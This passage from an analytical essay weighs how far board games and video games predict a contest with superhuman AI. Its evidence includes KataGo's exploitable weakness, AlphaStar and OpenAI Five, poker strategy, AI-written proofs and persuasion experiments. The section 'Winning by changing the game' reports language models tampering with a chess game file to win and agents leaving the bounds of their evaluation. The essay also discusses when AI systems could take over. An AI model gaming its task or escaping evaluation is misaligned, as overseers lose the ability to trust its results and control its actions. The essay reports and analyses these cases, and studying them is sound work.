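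The difference in skill seems to have mattered. The beginner couldn't follow more than a move or two of analysis, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do just as convincingly. Miller and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. They also expected that a friendly adviser might have to recommend moves that look strong to the player as well as being strong. Otherwise the player may reject good advice, as Alex did with the sacrifice.

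Zane organised only these two games, and none of the advisers was close to superhuman. *AI debate*, a related exercise from November 2023, asks readers to judge a written argument between two imaginary AIs about a chess position. In another online test, a participant questioned the advisers, became 75% confident in a move and was wrong. The participant thought catching the mistake would have taken at least two more questions. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that being able to check advice helps most when the adviser isn't too far ahead.

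### Flaws that the program can't repair

KataGo kept losing to the same attack without detecting the pattern. People noticed it, and David Wu, KataGo's developer, added ring positions to its training. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he reported that KataGo's evaluation of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

A general system might review its own defeats, read what its attackers had published and design its own practice. A person can read about the cyclic attack and watch for it in the next game, but KataGo can't. Games therefore probably make a general system look easier to exploit than it would be, because a weakness that lasted for years in KataGo might last only days in a general system. If the system changed itself while fixing its weaknesses, an explanation of how it worked could also go out of date.

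A system might not be able to find its own blind spots, since it would be looking for them with the same judgement that made the error. The Go program KataGo remained vulnerable even after nine rounds of automated attack and defence. However, it could learn only by playing more games. A system that could understand "a ring of stones isn't automatically safe" might apply the lesson more widely, but the Go experiments don't show whether it would.

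### How much extra skill is worth

Most of these differences make games too hopeful a guide to general superintelligence. The main reason games might be too bleak a guide is that skill may count for less elsewhere. In Go, a small advantage on each move adds up, and a player who finishes half a point ahead wins.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people are already close to the best possible performance in some important tasks, such as forecasting world events and persuading people. Much of the error that trained people still make at these tasks may come from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, particularly when those people work in teams.

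The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how such a ceiling would work. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A better forecaster can reduce only the second term. For events with a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and someone who always says 60% averages 0.22. Even a far more intelligent forecaster could improve on that person's score only slightly.

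It is hard to know where the ceiling is. If half of those events really had a 95% chance and the other half 45%, anyone who could tell them apart would average about 0.15. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that people can't tell from their own level of understanding how random the world is. It points out that predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also argues that newer results are already undermining the predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

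Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes their conclusion true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. In chess, human partners could eventually add little to the engine. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, responds to the suggestion that their view is almost tautological by saying that it still contradicts the superintelligence view. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes their position, describing it as the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

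Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, separates tasks by how much room they leave for improvement. Nobody can design a fork twice as good as existing ones. Weather forecasting may also leave little room, because small uncertainties grow until prediction becomes impossible. Competitive tasks usually leave much more, because being slightly better than an opponent remains valuable however good both sides are. Chess and Go are competitive tasks, so they may lead us to overestimate what superhuman skill could achieve in general. Grace still guesses that many tasks outside games leave a lot of room for improvement.

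Games also match one person against one program, whereas people usually get things done together. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat smarter than any individual could therefore still be much less capable than a society, especially one whose members have good AI tools.

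Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages, such as money, allies and legal rights. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She argues that human skill varies widely, in reply to the objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst players, while guesses at the gap between amateur and random play range from 400 to 2,800 points.

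This evidence suggests that a modest lead in intelligence may not be decisive, but it is weaker evidence about what a very large lead could do. Income also depends on what people want and where they were born, and even the most intelligent person can't make thousands of copies of themselves. Still, the evidence gives a reason to think that games make people's prospects look worse than they are. If skill matters less outside games, people lose less by failing to follow a system or learn from it, and they may not need to exploit its errors to compete with it.

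### Expecting to lose without foreseeing how

People who use chess as an analogy for superintelligence can reply that they are claiming only that someone facing a better opponent should expect to lose, even without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky makes this forecast about Kasparov, and it doesn't require the world to resemble a chessboard.

| Difference | Games look too hopeful about | Games look too bleak about | Does the modest claim need this feature of games? |
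|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Following | Exploiting | No, if the opponent is better under the actual conditions |
| Visible position | Following and learning | Exploiting | No, but luck makes the forecast less certain |
| Exact results | All three | The size of the gap | Yes, to know who is better |
| Unchanging opponent | Exploiting | – | No |
| No motive to mislead | All three | – | No |
| No self-repair | Following and exploiting | – | No |
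| High value of skill | – | The cost of being less skilled | Yes |

Several of the differences strengthen the claim. An opponent's moves are harder to foresee if it can take actions that nobody has listed, use hidden information and lie. People also found the clearest exception to the forecast, the cyclic attack, by studying an opponent that stayed the same and couldn't repair itself. They would have less reason to expect another such exception against an opponent that could change and repair itself.

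Exact results matter because they show who the better player is. Kasparov had a long record, and AlphaGo Zero had hundreds of games against earlier programs. A new general system would have no record of contests with humanity. Its scores on separate tasks would be useful evidence, but they might not show how well it could pursue a plan in the real world, where tasks interact and people can respond. The modest claim is about what to expect from a better opponent, so someone would still have to establish that the system is one before applying it.

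The analogy with board games also assumes a contest, so it can't settle what a general system would want. A chess program opposes the other player because that is its role in the game, but an AI system might not want anything that conflicts with what people want. Grace notes that even a system with goals might care only about the near future, and someone who mainly wants to win the timed game in front of them has no reason to spend that time gathering resources.

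The difference that most challenges the modest claim is how much skill helps. A beginner can expect to lose to Stockfish at chess but not at tic-tac-toe. Even in chess, a grandmaster given an extra knight beat a strong engine. In any conflict with a new AI system, people would start with a large advantage, including control of nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons. Anyone who expects people to lose has to argue that the system's own advantage would be larger. Grace thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems can do in total. If their combined ability only slightly exceeded von Neumann's, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if it matched that of a million present-day civilisations, they probably could.

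## Evidence from settings less orderly than board games

In poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the position and have to guess the rest. Programs have beaten leading professionals at all three.

### Bluffing at the right rate

In 2017 a program called Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker. Dharna and colleagues write that it relied on aggressive overbets, which top players did not use at the time. An overbet is a bet larger than the pot, the chips already at stake.

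Libratus aimed to play close to a Nash equilibrium, and a simplified example shows why such play is hard to exploit. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player makes a final bet of 200. The opponent can fold and lose nothing more, or pay 200 for a chance to win 300. If 40% of such bets are bluffs, and calling wins against every bluff and loses to every real hand, then calling gains on average

0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 200 = 0

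This is the same as folding. The bettor could announce the 40% in advance without losing anything, because the opponent still wouldn't know whether this particular bet was a bluff. At a full equilibrium, a player could announce the whole strategy, and the best an opponent could do in the long run would still be to break even. People could therefore understand such a strategy completely without being able to exploit it, whereas in Go they could beat KataGo once they understood its mistake about rings.

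No program plays a large poker game perfectly, so Libratus must have had some errors to find. The guarantee also covers only two players. With three or more, two opponents' choices can together cost a player money even if that player follows an equilibrium strategy. A later program, Pluribus, defeated professionals at six-player poker without such a guarantee, so the evidence for its strength is its results.

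Anyone can copy an overbet, but it works only with suitable hands and the right share of bluffs, which are hard to learn from watching a few games. Measuring what professionals learned from these programs would take a before-and-after comparison like those for Go, but with far more games, because luck with the cards can hide a small improvement for thousands of hands.

### A professional's win against AlphaStar

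StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and fight with armies in real time. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a program that first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league, where many versions of it played one another. The league kept old versions as opponents so that new ones wouldn't lose the ability to beat earlier strategies.

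In December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, 5–0, and then beat the stronger Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. A month later, MaNa won a live game against a new version. According to a forum report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he scouted carefully and overpowered AlphaStar's mass of Stalker units with an army of Immortals.

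Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, writes that MaNa exploited AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. If that is why he won, he found the weakness without a computer's help, in his sixth game against the program. But Korzekwa thinks two other explanations are more likely. Earlier versions could see the whole visible map at once, while the one he beat had to move a camera as people do. It had also trained for only seven days, and versions with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the versions that beat MaNa in December. A poster in the same forum thread also recalled MaNa saying that his best-known trick, landing Immortals in the program's base, had not won him the game.

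DeepMind later built the search for weaknesses into the training. The league then had three pools, as KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains:

- Main agents trained against themselves and all past players in the league.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents.
- League exploiters trained against all past players.

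AlphaStar's main exploiters resemble the adversaries that researchers trained against KataGo, except that AlphaStar's main agents kept learning while the exploiters trained against them. AlphaStar is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether training against varied opponents removes the weaknesses that self-play leaves.

DeepMind (2019) reports that the resulting program ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. But in some of the games DeepMind published, players at the top rank, Grandmaster, beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun towers. This is surprising because versions in the first league had themselves favoured quick cannon attacks early in training. So the league didn't remove every weakness that people could find unaided. However, a program ranked above 99.8% of players can still be weaker than the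 best professionals, so we can learn less about superhuman systems from its losses than from KataGo's.

StarCraft also adds an obstacle to learning that board games lack, because a player can understand exactly how AlphaStar won a battle and still be physically unable to copy it. AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than the professionals on average, but it concentrated them in combat. Korzekwa found that each of its wins against MaNa included a five-second burst at nearly 500 actions per minute or more, with no wasted clicks. Professionals in combat usually peaked at 200 to 350.

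One professional, TLO, said he had seen strategies he had never thought of. The other, MaNa, said he had realised how much his play depended on forcing human opponents into mistakes. DeepMind chose to publish these first impressions, and nobody measured whether either man played better afterwards.

### The teams that beat OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 characters, called heroes, and left out a few items. Such limits can protect a program from situations it hasn't trained for. The choice of heroes alone can matter a great deal. In an exhibition the year before, the audience picked bad heroes for the program,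 and the human team won that game (OpenAI, 2018).

After OpenAI Five beat the champions, OpenAI (2019) opened it to the public for four days to see whether anyone could reliably beat it. OpenAI had learned that clever strategies could exploit an earlier program for one-against-one play. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games counted as wins because people abandoned them, often when they were losing. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

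Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team had ten of them and that only three others won three in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins got them consecutively by split-pushing, which means attacking several parts of the map at once instead of gathering for one big fight. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so the streak is strong evidence of a repeatable method. The team found this method without training a program of its own.

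Splitting up plausibly worked against OpenAI Five because the system relied heavily on large group battles. Berner and colleagues describe early versions that fell far behind when opponents avoided such fights. The final version had learned to gather resources when it was behind, but a team that kept splitting up may still have prevented the battles it handled best.

People found this method with very little practice. GamesBeat puts all the human play during the event at 10.7 years of game time, about as much as the program generated in 12 minutes of training. At OpenAI's own average of 250 years a day, it would be about an hour. People had used KataGo for years without finding the cyclic attack. Thousands of Dota teams were trying to win in their own ways, and split-pushing is an ordinary Dota strategy, whereas few KataGo users had any reason to keep attacking large rings.

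The method was apparently hard to copy, or at least few teams copied it in time. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes a comment that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against ordinary game bots. OpenAI retired the program from competition that month, so it is unknown how many teams would have learned to beat it.

People who played alongside OpenAI Five told OpenAI that they had learned from it. Some of its habits are easy to describe. It moved heroes around the map more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and used powerful abilities that people tend to save. A player could try any of these, but it is hard to know when the risk is worth taking.

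### Winning by changing the game

These video games have more possible actions than Go, but their rules still limit what a program can do. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to beat a chess engine and found that some tampered with the game instead of playing better chess. An observer who expected such a model to win might be right about the result but wrong about how the model would achieve it. The observer would also learn nothing from the win about the model's skill at chess.

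Tampering of this kind is hard to foresee but can be easy to explain afterwards. Anyone can understand how overwriting the file that stores a chess position wins the game, even without chess expertise. To prevent it, the people running the game have to know about its files and permissions as well as chess.

This also happens outside chess. Dharna and colleagues describe a general risk that a system will learn to break the constraints of its training environment in ways its developers thought impossible. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had left the bounds of their evaluation.

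### Proofs that are easier to check than to follow

Mathematics also has strict rules that a computer can enforce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

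Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A successful check is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however strange the argument looks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

But Lean proofs cover only part of the release. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalised results at about 300. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports an OpenAI representative's statement that the company published about half the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are only the first errors found, so we can't use them to estimate the total.

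The most famous claims remain unconfirmed. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The manuscript claims to rule out zeros in a region where the hypothesis implies there are none, a weaker result than the hypothesis itself. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. His remark describes how important the result would be and doesn't confirm the proof.

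Early reports suggest that mathematicians understand little of the material so far. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of its author who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other researchers found explanations that made no sense, and some results that people had already proved. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

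These complaints come from a few people in the first days after the release, and experts often need months to absorb a difficult human proof. Part of the problem may also be bad writing, which would be easier to fix than ideas too hard for humans to understand. For example, someone had to edit the manuscript on the zeta function to make it readable.

A machine-checked proof that nobody follows is somewhat like an endgame tablebase, since both give a reliable answer without an idea that people can use elsewhere. But a proof is more promising to study, because every step is written down. A mathematician can look for the key step, simplify the rest and try the same method on another problem. This may already have happened with an earlier result. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, also by an AI model, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. By August, OpenAI had claimed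 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof had inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in the claim, but other mathematicians can check it by reading the later papers to see what they take from the disproof.

### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion has no rules that decide who won, so researchers have to estimate the result from many conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group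 chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
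| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader did better than the AI models' average once the researchers allowed for chance.

The coaching was a direct test of whether people can learn from a system that has beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could question the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

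The debaters had learned what the AI did but couldn't do it fast enough. Even after coaching, they took 110 seconds to write a message of about 59 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length from before coaching, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

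This explanation is better tested than most explanations of moves in Go, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the advantage disappeared. But the test doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of length, or prove that the number of claims caused the advantage.

Participants were poor at spotting the AI's mistakes. The accuracy of a persuader's claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Unlike a Go player who trusts a bad evaluation and loses a group, participants may never find out that a claim was false.

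The AI also had an advantage in influencing a small real decision. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. An effect on new donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

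These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people already persuade nearly as well as possible, at least in text conversations between strangers. People might compare better with AI when they talk face to face or when the listener already trusts them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, more specifically, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The experiments didn't test that directly, because participants only changed their opinions about policies or gave away part of a £1 bonus.

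Expert humans could also be near a more limited ceiling, the most that short, slow messages can achieve. The tie at human speed is consistent with this, but also with the AI and the debaters being equally far below that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to compete well with AI particularly when they worked in teams, and would rather compare AI with people who use AI. In these experiments, each persuader worked alone, and the researchers disabled pasting to prevent anyone from sending AI-written text. A team that divided the research and typing, or used an AI to draft its messages, could supply facts much faster than a single debater.
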